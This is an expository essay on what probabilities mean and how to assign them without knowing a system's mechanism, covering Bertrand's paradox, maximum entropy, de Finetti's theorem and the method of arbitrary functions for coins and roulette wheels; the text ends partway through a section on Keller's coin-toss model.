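# Probability for systems whose mechanism is unknown: when it expresses ignorance and when it describes chance in the world

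## What a probability can describe: missing knowledge or chance in the world

Probability theory is the branch of mathematics that assigns events numbers from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) and gives rules for combining them. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat began its rigorous study in the 1650s, in letters about gambling. Genetics, insurance, weather forecasting and physics now depend on it. People agree much more widely on the rules than on what the numbers mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) opens with ordinary examples, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a probability of roughly 0.0004 that a radium atom decays within a year, and it is not obvious what would make either statement true.

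A probability can be interpreted as expressing what someone does not know about a system, such as the weather or an atom, or as describing chance in the system itself, which would be the same if nobody had ever thought about it. Someone who models a system without knowing its mechanism can assign the same probability under either interpretation, so we cannot tell from the number alone which one is right.

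### The covered coin and the decaying atom

In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration with a coin. He asks people for the probability that it will come up heads, and they readily answer "50–50". He then flips the coin, looks at it without showing anyone, and asks again. Most people hesitate before giving the same answer. Because the coin has already landed and Spiegelhalter knows the result, the second 1/2 expresses only the other people's ignorance.

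A radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within the hour. Of two such atoms prepared in the same way, one may decay after ten minutes and the other survive until the next day. Standard quantum theory contains no hidden difference between them that determined which would decay first. If the theory leaves nothing out, the 1/2 describes chance in the world, and no additional information beforehand would improve the prediction.

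To tell the two cases apart, let λ be the complete state of the system just before the outcome, including anything nobody knows. If P(outcome | λ), the probability of the outcome given that state, is always 0 or 1, then the original probability was *epistemic*, meaning that it lay between 0 and 1 only because the person using it lacked information. Otherwise the probability is *fundamental*, and complete knowledge of the earlier state and the laws of nature would not remove it. Some philosophers call fundamental probability ontic or intrinsic. Engineers call it aleatory, but they and many statisticians also use that word for any future coin toss, including one that the laws of mechanics may already have settled.

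Many probabilities mix the two kinds. The rule for combining them is

P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | λ) × P(λ),

where the sum runs over all the states the system might be in. P(λ) expresses uncertainty about which state is the actual one, and P(outcome | λ) is whatever uncertainty remains once the state is given. Leifer (2014), in *Is the quantum state real?*, calls it a fairly natural position, for people who believe in objective chance, to treat the first of these as epistemic and the second as objective.

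Suppose a sealed box holds one atom of either of two isotopes, which are equally likely as far as anyone knows and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 of decaying within the hour. The overall probability of decay is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, just as for the coin. Reading the label on the box changes it to 0.2 or 0.8. If decay is fundamentally chancy, no further information would change it again, and the variance can be divided into a part due to ignorance and a part due to chance. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 before anyone reads the label. Reading it removes the 0.09 that came from not knowing the isotope and leaves 0.16.

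The result of the test can depend on when it is applied. For the covered coin, the outcome is what people see when the hand lifts, and λ includes the face that is already up. For a coin still in the air, λ is its position, speed and spin, and mechanics is needed to determine whether these fix the result. A probability about an atom's decay can also come to express ignorance. Once a detector has recorded whether the atom decayed, a person who has not read the detector is in the same position as Spiegelhalter's audience.

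Nobody knows the complete state λ directly, so any verdict rests on a theory of what λ contains and can change when the theory does. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) makes the related point that whether someone classes a system as probabilistic or deterministic depends on what that person knows, even if the system's actual behaviour does not. The test also assumes that a complete state exists and that exactly one outcome occurs, and in some interpretations of quantum theory, one or the other is false.

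### Laplace's intelligence

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If it is true, P(outcome | λ) is 0 or 1 for every event, so every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is epistemic by the test.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of this view in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the situation of every being, and could analyse these data. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace based the argument on the principle that nothing happens without a cause and on the record of astronomy. The comet of 1456 had terrified Europe; Edmond Halley later recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and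 announced its next return, and Alexis Clairaut calculated how the large planets would disturb its path. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that "the only difference between them is that which comes from our ignorance".

That last step is a bold extrapolation from a few large bodies to everything. It is also a claim about what determines the future, not about what anyone can predict. Laplace thought that human beings would always remain infinitely far from the imagined intelligence, so they would still need probability even in a world without chance. He also held that probability depends partly on knowledge and partly on ignorance. For example, we may know that one of three events must occur but have no reason to expect any one of them over the others.

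### Credence, chance and frequency

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Two people can have different credences about the same covered coin without either being mistaken. A *chance* is a probability that belongs to a physical situation, whatever anyone believes. In *Probabilités et philosophie des mathématiques chez Cournot*, Martin traces an attempt to separate the objective and subjective meanings of probability to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1843.

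*Relative frequency* is the share of trials in which an outcome occurred. A coin that has landed heads 53 times in 100 tosses has a relative frequency of 0.53. It is tempting to say that chance simply is frequency, since frequencies can be counted. But a fair coin can produce any sequence whatever, and a coin that somebody tosses once and then melts down has a frequency of 0 or 1, however fair it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* therefore treats frequencies as evidence for chances and not as the chances themselves. It quotes the philosopher David Lewis, for whom people plainly do think that a coin or an atom has a certain chance, regardless of whether any similar coins or atoms exist. The mathematician Richard von Mises disagreed and confined probability to events that repeat. That restriction is hard to keep up in practice. Someone who knows that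 a coin is biased two to one towards heads ought to have a credence of 2/3 in heads on the next toss, and the natural explanation is that this particular toss has a chance of 2/3. (Philosophers call the rule that known chances should guide credences the Principal Principle.)

In this sense, chance is a property of the process that produces a result, not of the result itself. A coin that someone places heads up on a table shows the same face as a tossed coin that landed heads, but only the tossed coin shows it by chance.

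Spiegelhalter doubts that probabilities of everyday events describe chance in the world. A forecast temperature can be checked against a thermometer, but a 70% probability of rain has no true value to compare it with, because it either rains or does not. Spiegelhalter also considers endless repetitions of identical conditions a fiction, and thinks a person's supposed underlying tendency to have a heart attack in the next ten years looks impossible to verify. These are strong reasons to doubt that every useful probability estimates a chance, but weaker reasons to doubt that chances exist at all, since a quantity can be real even if no instrument can measure it from a single trial.

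### What probabilities are, and what they are about

Lists of the kinds of probability tend to mix two questions: what the uncertainty is about, and what a probability is. The philosopher D. H. Mellor's list, as *On the relation between quantum theory and probability* (2021) presents it, has three entries: chance, as with a nucleus that may decay in the next hour; epistemic probability, as in statistical physics, where nobody knows the exact initial conditions; and an agent's belief, such as the one behind a bet of 2 to 1 on a sports team. The first two differ in what the uncertainty is about, while the third is on the list because the probability is somebody's opinion.

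Bacciagaluppi (2019), in *Unscrambling Subjective and Epistemic Probabilities*, proposes using separate terms for these questions. "Subjective" and "objective" should describe what probabilities are, either degrees of belief that may differ between reasonable people or something that does not depend on anyone's opinion. "Epistemic" and "ontic" should describe what probabilities are about, either gaps in our knowledge of the facts or what the world itself leaves open. The λ test bears only on the second question.

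A probability can express a degree of belief even when the event is undetermined, as the atom shows. When the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist", he meant that probabilities are coherent degrees of belief and not properties of things, as Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*. A follower of de Finetti could also think that nothing in the atom's earlier state settles whether it will decay. For this person the 1/2 is subjective, because it is a degree of belief, but it concerns an open future rather than a fact that somebody has failed to look up. The physicists Caves, Fuchs and Schack defend the subjective part of this position in *Subjective probability and quantum certainty*, where they hold that even the probabilities that quantum theory appears to dictate are subjective. Berghofer (2024),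 in *Quantum Probabilities Are Objective Degrees of Epistemic Justification*, starts from similar ideas but treats the same probabilities as objective measures of how far a person's evidence justifies a belief.

Ordinary grammar can suggest whether a probability describes missing knowledge or chance in the world. Beethoven was baptised on 17 December 1770 and was probably born on the 16th. Bacciagaluppi observes that people say "if Beethoven was not born on the 16th, he was born on the 15th", which expresses a next best guess about a settled fact. But they say that if an atom were to survive this hour, it *would* have a probability of 0.5 of decaying in the next. That sentence describes what would happen, and it makes sense even to someone who knows everything about the atom's past.

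### Chancy processes and random-looking sequences

The word "random" is also confusing because people use it both for a process that involves chance and for a series of results with no pattern. In *Probability and Randomness*, Eagle separates the two and shows that either can occur without the other.

A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row. The chance of this is 1/2¹⁰⁰, about 8 in 10³¹, the same as for any other particular sequence of 100 heads and tails. The all-heads sequence looks suspicious because it is orderly, and mathematicians can define order without mentioning chance. A sequence is orderly if a description much shorter than the sequence can reproduce it. Few sequences are orderly in this sense. For any fixed method of description, at most one string of 0s and 1s in 1,024 has a description exactly ten digits shorter than itself. A chance process with two equally likely results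 will therefore nearly always produce a disorderly sequence, but it can produce an orderly one. When the chances are unequal, even the typical sequence is fairly orderly. In Eagle's example, someone rolls a pair of dice repeatedly and writes 1 for a double six and 0 otherwise. The record is nearly all zeros, though the process is as chancy as any other rolling of dice.

A deterministic rule can also produce digits that look random. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) gives 011011100101..., a string the mathematician David Champernowne studied in 1933. In the long run, every block of digits of a given length appears equally often, as it would with a fair coin. Yet anyone who knows the rule can calculate the millionth digit. The pseudorandom number generators in ordinary computers achieve the same effect with less obvious rules. A record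 with no apparent pattern is therefore evidence of a chance process, sometimes good evidence, but it cannot rule out a deterministic one.

### The mind projection fallacy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory as Logic*, accuses scientists of a "mind projection fallacy", which takes two forms. People either mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or mistake their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature, so that "I do not know the cause" becomes "there is no cause". Jaynes saw this fallacy in everyday technical talk of "random variables" and "stochastic processes", which treats randomness as a property like mass, and most of all in the orthodox reading of quantum theory. He argued that an experiment could show at most that nobody had found a cause for an event, not that the event had none.

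Jaynes's main example is the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for events such as clicks in a radiation counter. If clicks arrive at an average rate r, the probability of n clicks in a time t is e^(−rt)(rt)ⁿ/n!. Jaynes argued that data can fit this formula even when the clicks influence one another, although some writers had taken a good fit as proof that they do not. One could write a hundred completely deterministic computer programs that use a complicated rule to compute the time of each click from the times of the earlier ones, and their output would still match the formula and show no correlations. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more data.

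The same formula shows that a probability need not reflect a cause. Suppose a counter registered ten clicks in an hour, and someone asks how many came in the first half-hour. The rate r drops out of the calculation, and the probabilities are the same as for the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The probability of exactly four clicks in the first half-hour is 210/1,024, or about 0.21. The hour's total gives information about the clicks but did not cause them. This part of Jaynes's case is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether r describes a real chance.

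The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the argument that probability describes an observer's knowledge in *Probability is in the Mind*. If you know that a coin is biased, but not which way or by how much, 1/2 is the sensible probability of heads while the tossed coin is still hidden under your hand. Yet 1/2 is the one value that a biased coin's supposed tendency to land heads cannot have. In a second example, a machine tosses coins and gets heads half the time, while a robot with sharp eyes predicts each toss with 90% accuracy. Yudkowsky denies that there is a "real probability" for the robot and a human onlooker to disagree about; the robot has more information. Probabilities in card games also depend on the evidence, even when the hand is the same. Suppose a player is dealt two cards from a pack of two aces and two twos. If the player truthfully answers yes to "do you have at least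 one ace?", the probability of a pair of aces is 1/5. If the question was "do you have the ace of spades?", a truthful yes makes it 1/3.

These examples show that some probabilities express ignorance, and that people readily mistake them for properties of coins and cards. They do not rule out another kind of probability. In each example, the missing information exists somewhere, under a hand or in the settings of a machine, so a better-informed observer can predict more accurately. Suppose instead that a robot with the complete state λ and unlimited computing power still predicted only 90% of the tosses correctly. Ignorance would not explain the remaining 10%, and it would be natural to call it chance. Whether anything in nature behaves like this is a question about physics, and reflection on how minds handle uncertainty cannot answer it either way.

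Jaynes's remark about experiments also gives determinism less support than it seems to. A failed search for a cause does not prove that there was none, but it does not suggest that there was one either. Inferring indeterminism from ignorance alone would be a fallacy, but it is an ordinary scientific inference, which may turn out wrong, when it rests on a well-confirmed theory that nobody can plausibly reduce to a non-probabilistic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the existence of such theories as some evidence that there are chances. Even Spiegelhalter, who thinks probability can rarely be said to exist, makes an exception for the subatomic world.

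## Assigning probabilities when nothing is known of the mechanism

People often need probabilities for a system without knowing how it works. They may have only a list of possible outcomes, an average, or a record of past trials, and each supports a different method.

### Symmetry and the principle of indifference

To assign probabilities, we need at least a list of possible outcomes. The *principle of indifference*, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes, gives these outcomes equal probabilities if we know no reason to expect one rather than another. Each face of a symmetrical die gets 1/6. The principle is a rule for reasoning from limited information, so a surprising result does not refute it. In *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws*, Bricmont (2019) considers a coin about which we know only that it has two faces and looks symmetrical. If it lands tails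 a thousand times, 1/2 was still the right probability to start with, but the coin is probably not symmetrical.

The difficulty is choosing which outcomes to treat as equally probable. Someone who tosses two coins could list the possible numbers of heads (0, 1 or 2) and give "no heads" a probability of 1/3, or list the four possible sequences and give it 1/4. *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that this can happen even when the number of outcomes is finite, because the outcomes that a problem mentions may not be the right ones to treat as equal. Experience with coins favours the four sequences, but we may have no such experience with an unfamiliar system.

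The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. Someone draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? If the circle has radius R, a chord whose midpoint is a distance d from the centre has length 2√(R² − d²), and the triangle's side is R√3. The chord is therefore longer than the side whenever d is less than R/2. Indifference then gives three answers:

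- If every distance d from 0 to R is equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
- If one end of the chord is fixed and every direction from it is equally likely, the long chords take up 60 of the 180 available degrees, and the probability is 1/3.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the long chords have midpoints in an inner circle with a quarter of the area, and the probability is 1/4.

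Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that if the principle of indifference requires only that rotating the circle leaves the probability unchanged, any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with it.

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that the answer is 1/2 after all. He thought people should be indifferent between problems rather than between outcomes. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, so if the question has an answer, it cannot depend on either. Jaynes pictured someone throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. If size makes no difference, the density of midpoints at distance r from the centre must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q, and the probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. This rules out equally likely directions, because they produce midpoints that follow a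 different formula. If position makes no difference either, the probabilities must also agree for two overlapping circles crossed by the same straws. They agree only if q = 1, which gives 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague tested this prediction by throwing broom straws at a circle five inches across, and the lengths of 128 chords fitted it closely. Jaynes argued that any other pattern of chords would differ from one circle to the next, and that a person who can barely hit the circle is not skilful enough to produce such a difference. He did not believe that ignorance makes outcomes equally frequent.

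In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) objects that the choice of straws had already settled the answer. Suppose someone instead throws darts, each with a straw that pivots on it, and turns each straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves a little, the midpoint stays where the dart landed and the chord changes. Requiring that position not matter now gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4. In another procedure, someone walks from the centre in the direction a spinner points, and at the edge spins it again to choose the direction of the chord. This gives 1/3, and Drory shows that it respects the same symmetries. I think the objection succeeds against the claim of a unique answer, but it does not refute Jaynes's prediction for thrown straws.

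Jaynes did not see how to apply his method to a puzzle about a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if every share of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, but 1/3 if every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

*Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) explains why averaging over all possible ways of throwing the straw does not settle the probability without a measure of length. If the average favours no part of the range of distances over any other part of equal length, it gives the uniform distribution, and so 1/2 for straws. But this presupposes a way to tell which parts are equally long. The paper proves that no probability distribution stays the same both when parts of equal length change places and when some parts stretch while others shrink. Only the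 uniform distribution is unchanged by the first, and it fails the second because squeezing the lower half of the range into its lowest quarter puts a probability of 1/2 where the uniform distribution has 1/4. The measure of length has to come from the physical set-up, which someone ignorant of the mechanism may not know.

### Maximum entropy and the die that averages 4.5

Suppose we know an average as well as the possible outcomes. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* presents a problem from lectures that Jaynes gave in 1962. Someone has tossed a die many times and tells us only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face for the next toss.

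Many sets of probabilities have this average. One gives 1/2 each to four and five and nothing to the other faces, but it rules out a six for no reason. The *principle of maximum entropy* selects the set with the largest Shannon entropy,

S = −Σ pₓ ln pₓ,

where pₓ is the probability of x spots. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is 0 if one face is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 6 or about 1.79, if all six are equally likely. Bricmont describes the method as the modern version of the principle of indifference.

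To solve the problem, we maximise S while keeping Σ pₓ = 1 and Σ x pₓ = 4.5. By the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, the derivative of S with respect to each pₓ, which is −ln pₓ − 1, must equal a constant plus a multiple of x. So ln pₓ changes by the same amount with each extra spot, and the probabilities have an exponential form:

pₓ = e^(λx) / (e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ)).

If λ = 0, every face has probability 1/6 and the average is 3.5. An average of 4.5 requires λ ≈ 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot.

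| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy of this set is about 1.61, compared with 0.69 for the set that allows only fours and fives. A counting argument supports the choice. In a long run of N tosses, the number of records with given shares of each face grows roughly as e^(NS), where S is the entropy of those shares, so nearly all the records that average 4.5 have shares close to those in the table. This argument assumes that all records are equally likely before anyone learns the average, so it still relies on indifference.

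The method lets a modeller use an average without inventing further facts, but it cannot make up for missing facts. If the die had landed only on four and five, equally often, the average would be the same and the method would still give a six a probability of 0.347. It also treats an average from ten tosses the same as one from ten million, unless the modeller separately allows for error. As MIT's *Principle of Maximum Entropy* notes, someone must identify the possible states before applying the method. Shackel and Rowbottom find in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that the method does no better than the principle of indifference on Bertrand's problem and leads to a new paradox.

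Maximum entropy can prevent learning. A forum post, *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, describes Jaynes's "poorly informed robot", which gives every sequence of N coin tosses the same probability, 1/2^N. After 99 heads in a row, the robot still gives heads and tails equal probability on the next toss. Learning from a record requires starting with unequal probabilities for the sequences.

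### Exchangeable trials and de Finetti's theorem

A modeller often has a record of successes and failures and sees no significance in their order. The trials are *exchangeable* for that modeller if all sequences with the same number of successes are equally probable. For example, SSF, SFS and FSS have the same probability. Exchangeable trials need not be independent. A run of successes can make another success more probable, which cannot happen with independent tosses of a coin whose bias is known.

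Around 1930 de Finetti proved a theorem about sequences that would remain exchangeable however many trials were added. In its simplest form, the probability of any particular sequence of n trials with k successes is

P = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(θ) dθ,

where f is a probability density over the numbers from 0 to 1, the same for every n and k. Someone who believed that each trial had the same fixed chance θ of success, but did not know its value, would write down exactly this formula. For that person, f(θ) would express how plausible each value was.

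By the theorem, a modeller who assumes only that the order of the trials carries no information can calculate as if there were an unknown fixed chance, without believing in one. De Finetti could thus explain why talk of unknown chances is useful even if probabilities are only degrees of belief. Someone who believes in chances can take θ to be a real property of the trials and will make the same predictions.

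The condition about adding trials is necessary. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and someone draws both without putting the first back. Red-then-black and black-then-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no fixed chance, known or unknown, allows one ball of each colour while making two reds impossible. The theorem does not apply because a third draw is impossible.

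### The rule of succession

To calculate a probability from de Finetti's formula, we must choose f. Laplace treated all values of θ as equally likely, so f(θ) = 1. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is called the *rule of succession*.

Take 7 successes in 10 trials. The probability of an eighth success is the probability of the record followed by a success, divided by the probability of the record alone:

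∫₀¹ θ⁸(1 − θ)³ dθ ÷ ∫₀¹ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = (8! 3!/12!) ÷ (7! 3!/11!) = 8/12 = 2/3.

This is slightly closer to 1/2 than the observed frequency of 0.7. Ten successes in ten trials would give 11/12, so a short perfect record does not make another success certain. With 700 successes in 1,000 trials the answer is 701/1,002, which is almost the same as the observed frequency.

The choice of f matters when the record is short. Someone who had already seen 50 successes and 50 failures in the same kind of trial would have 57 successes in 110, and would put the probability of success on the next trial at 58/112, or about 0.52. The uniform f also has the same problem as the wine and water, since making all values of θ equally likely does not make all values of θ² equally likely. More data reduce the disagreement, provided that nobody's f excludes the values that the data support. Laplace applied the rule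 to the rising of the Sun, and added that the probability is far greater for someone who understands why the Sun rises.

### Probability as a stable frequency

Frequentists avoid choosing f, because they define a probability as the share of successes in a long series of trials, not as a degree of belief. In practice they estimate it from the results of past trials. Steeger (2018), in *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories*, draws two rules from the physicist Richard Feynman's lectures. The first is to expect a measured frequency to lie close to the estimated probability, and the second is to keep the estimate if it does. "Close" means within two or three standard deviations, and for n independent trials with probability p the standard deviation of the frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n). For ten tosses of a fair coin this is 0.16, so seven heads are no reason to abandon an estimate of 1/2. For 1,000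 tosses it is 0.016, and 700 heads would be more than 12 standard deviations from 1/2.

Louis Vervoort develops a recent version of the frequentist view in *A unified interpretation of probability*. On his account, an outcome has a probability only if people can repeat the same conditions many times, at least in principle, and the outcome's frequency settles on a value to within some stated precision. That value is the probability. Vervoort divides the conditions into the object, whatever sets it going and whatever registers the result. For a die, these are the die, the throwing hand and the table. The same die shows an ace with probability 1/6 if someone throws it normally, but with probability 1 if someone always places it ace up, so the probability of 1/6 cannot belong to the die alone. For a radioactive nucleus, the surroundings take the place of the hand and the table.

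This account handles Bertrand's chords well. They have no single probability because Bertrand did not say how to produce them. The account also gives modellers reason not to assume that frequencies will be stable. Vervoort describes experiments in which oil droplets bounce across a vibrating film of oil. The chance of finding a droplet in a given region is stable only for precise combinations of droplet size, viscosity and vibration, which took physicists weeks or months, possibly years, to find.

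A drawback of Vervoort's account is that many events people care about have no probability. For example, it makes no sense on this account to give a scientific probability that a particular dictator will start a world war, because nobody can repeat the conditions. The account is also somewhat circular, since it counts conditions as identical to the extent that they produce the same stable frequencies. If a frequency fails to settle, one can always say that the conditions were not really the same.

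Jaynes held the opposite view, that probability theory is most useful for individual cases. Suppose the probability of eight or more successes in ten trials is 0.46 beforehand, and the first six trials produce only three. Eight successes are now impossible, so the earlier figure is irrelevant to this run, even if it is accurate for runs in general. A frequentist can accept this by treating runs that begin with three successes in six as a separate class. The two sides still disagree about cases like the dictator, where no suitable class exists and people must still decide what to do.

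### Calibration and scoring

New outcomes can test probabilities, whatever their source. Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. This test is imprecise when the sample is small. Even if 70% is the correct probability of rain on each of 100 independent days, the number of rainy days could easily be anywhere from 61 to 79.

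Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A *scoring rule* also rewards forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple one in 1950. Each forecast p scores (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and a lower average is better. Saying 50% every day scores 0.25, while a calibrated forecaster who says 90% on half of the days and 10% on the others scores 0.09.

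If an event happens with frequency q and the forecast is always p, the average Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The best forecast is therefore p = q, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the variance of the outcome. Better information may reduce it, as reading the label did for the boxed atom, but we cannot tell from the score alone whether the rest comes from ignorance or from chance.

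Another common rule gives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, a model of the die that allowed only fours and fives would incur an infinite penalty the first time a six came up.

Scores can also reveal inconsistent probabilities before the outcome is known. Someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain gets a total Brier score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both numbers to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50 either way. Steeger adopts de Finetti's requirement that a person's estimates never allow such a guaranteed improvement.

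### Drift, dependence and the reference class

A model can match the overall frequency and still be wrong. One cause is *drift*, a gradual change in the conditions. Vervoort imagines a die that slowly evaporates on one side, and gives the more practical examples of a new vaccine changing the number of patients in a hospital and climate change altering the frequency of rainy days. The order of the results then matters, so the trials are no longer exchangeable. Comparing the early and late parts of a record can reveal this. Suppose 1,000 trials include 500 successes, which looks like a fair coin, but 300 came in the first half and 200 in the second. The frequencies in the two halves differ by 0.2, whereas if the chance had been constant and the trials independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.03.

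*Dependence* between trials is easy to miss because it can leave the overall frequency unchanged. A coin that alternated heads and tails would land heads half the time, and a constant forecast of 50% would be calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every toss. Counting how often heads follows heads would reveal the pattern. Dependence can also make a record seem more informative than it is. If 100 results consist of ten independent blocks of ten identical outcomes, they contain only as much information as ten independent trials, and the standard deviation of the frequency is about three times what the formula for 100 independent trials gives.

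The *reference class* is the group of cases from which a modeller takes a frequency. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's 10,000 past patients had a complication, but 30% of the 200 who were over eighty did. A new patient of eighty-five belongs to both groups. The narrower group seems more relevant, but adding further details soon leaves too few cases for a reliable frequency. Vervoort considers the problem solved, because a probability is always relative to a well-defined experiment. This explains why 10% and 30% can both be correct, but the doctor still doesn't know which to use. If forecasts of 10% are calibrated for patients as a whole but badly wrong for those over eighty, age belongs in the model. Such checks work only for recorded features, and knowing how the outcomes arise is often the best guide to which features to record.

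## Deriving stable odds from known mechanics: coins and roulette

If we know a system's mechanism, we can sometimes derive the odds from it. Coins and roulette wheels are the standard examples, because mechanics determines the outcome once somebody has launched them. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a coin-tossing machine, and Texas Public Radio's *the not so random coin toss* (2004) reports that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way. Yet coins tossed by hand land heads about half the time, whoever tosses them. To derive the odds, we have to explain this regularity from the mechanics, as well as the individual results.

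### The method of arbitrary functions

A wheel has red and black arcs alternating round its rim. Someone spins it, friction stops it, and the arc opposite a fixed pointer wins. The winning colour depends only on the total angle the wheel turns through before it stops. People spin with different strengths, so the probability density of this angle could have almost any shape. The *method of arbitrary functions*, named after this unknown density, shows that the shape usually makes very little difference to the odds.

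The idea goes back to an 1886 book by the German physiologist Johannes von Kries, who measured probabilities by the relative sizes of ranges of possibilities, or *Spielräume*. In an example from *A Humean Guide to Spielraum Probabilities*, the range of speeds from 3 to 5 miles per hour is twice as large as the range from 4 to 5. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré later gave the idea a mathematical form. Mazliak (2012) concludes in *Poincaré's Odds* that Poincaré knew nothing of von Kries's work.

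The argument compares neighbouring arcs. Let each arc have width ε, and let f be the density of the total rotation. Suppose that f is zero outside an interval of length L, which holds a whole number of red–black pairs, and that its slope never exceeds M in either direction. Each point x in a red arc has a partner x + ε in the next black arc, and the densities at the two points differ by at most Mε. Over the whole width of the arcs, the two probabilities therefore differ by at most Mε × ε = Mε². There are L/(2ε) such pairs, so

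|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ (L/2ε) × Mε² = MLε/2.

Poincaré's version, as Mazliak presents it, compares the highest and lowest densities within each pair of arcs. This gives a bound twice as large, but the difference still vanishes as the arcs become narrower.

For example, suppose a wheel has 36 arcs and always makes between 20 and 30 turns, with a triangular density that peaks at 25. Measured in turns, the triangle has a base of 10 and an area of 1, so its height is 0.2 and its slope is 0.2/5 = 0.04. With ε = 1/36, the bound is 0.04 × 10 × (1/36)/2, or about 0.006, so the probability of red must lie between 0.497 and 0.503. In this symmetrical case the difference is zero, because one colour gains on the rising side exactly what it loses on the falling side. Someone who usually spins harder might produce a triangle that peaks at 28 turns. Its steeper side has a slope of 0.1, but the bound is still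 only about 0.014.

The general result holds without a limit on the slope, but we need that limit to say how narrow the arcs must be. Butterfield (2011) notes in *Less is Different* that the French mathematician Émile Borel required only a continuous density, and that Maurice Fréchet weakened the condition further.

A real wheel has a fixed number of arcs, so the mathematician Eberhard Hopf considered faster and faster spins instead. If friction slows a wheel at a constant rate a, a wheel that starts with angular speed ω turns through ω²/(2a) before it stops. A small uncertainty Δω in the starting speed becomes an uncertainty of about ωΔω/a in the total rotation. Spinning twice as fast with the same Δω therefore spreads the total rotation over about twice as many turns. Hopf proved that the wheel's final position approaches a uniform distribution as the starting speed increases, even if the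 wheel is unbalanced and the friction depends on how far it has turned.

Poincaré used similar reasoning to explain why the asteroids are spread almost evenly round the zodiac. An asteroid that starts at longitude b and moves at an average rate a has longitude b + at after time t. If two asteroids start together but their rates differ by a thousandth of a turn per year, they are on opposite sides of the Sun after 500 years. Almost any initial arrangement with a smooth spread of rates therefore ends up nearly uniform.

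The odds need not be even. If each red arc were three times as wide as each black one, the probability of red would be close to 3/4. Rosenthal, in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, defines the probability of an outcome as the proportion of initial states that lead to it, provided that this proportion is about the same in every region of initial states that is not too small. Another example is Buffon's needle, in which someone drops a needle of length l onto a table with parallel lines a larger distance d apart. If every direction of the needle is equally likely, it crosses a line with probability 2l/(πd). Even if most throws land near the middle of the table, this probability changes little when the lines are close together.

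### Keller's coin

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller applied this reasoning to a simple model of a coin toss. The coin starts heads up with an upward speed u and turns at a constant rate ω about a horizontal axis through its centre. The model ignores air resistance, and the tosser catches the coin at its starting height, without a bounce. *How does a coin toss?* (George, 2019) derives the outcome from u and ω. Under gravitational acceleration g, the coin returns after a time 2u/g, so it turns through an angle of 2uω/g. It lands heads if this angle is within a quarter-turn of a whole number of turns, and tails otherwise.

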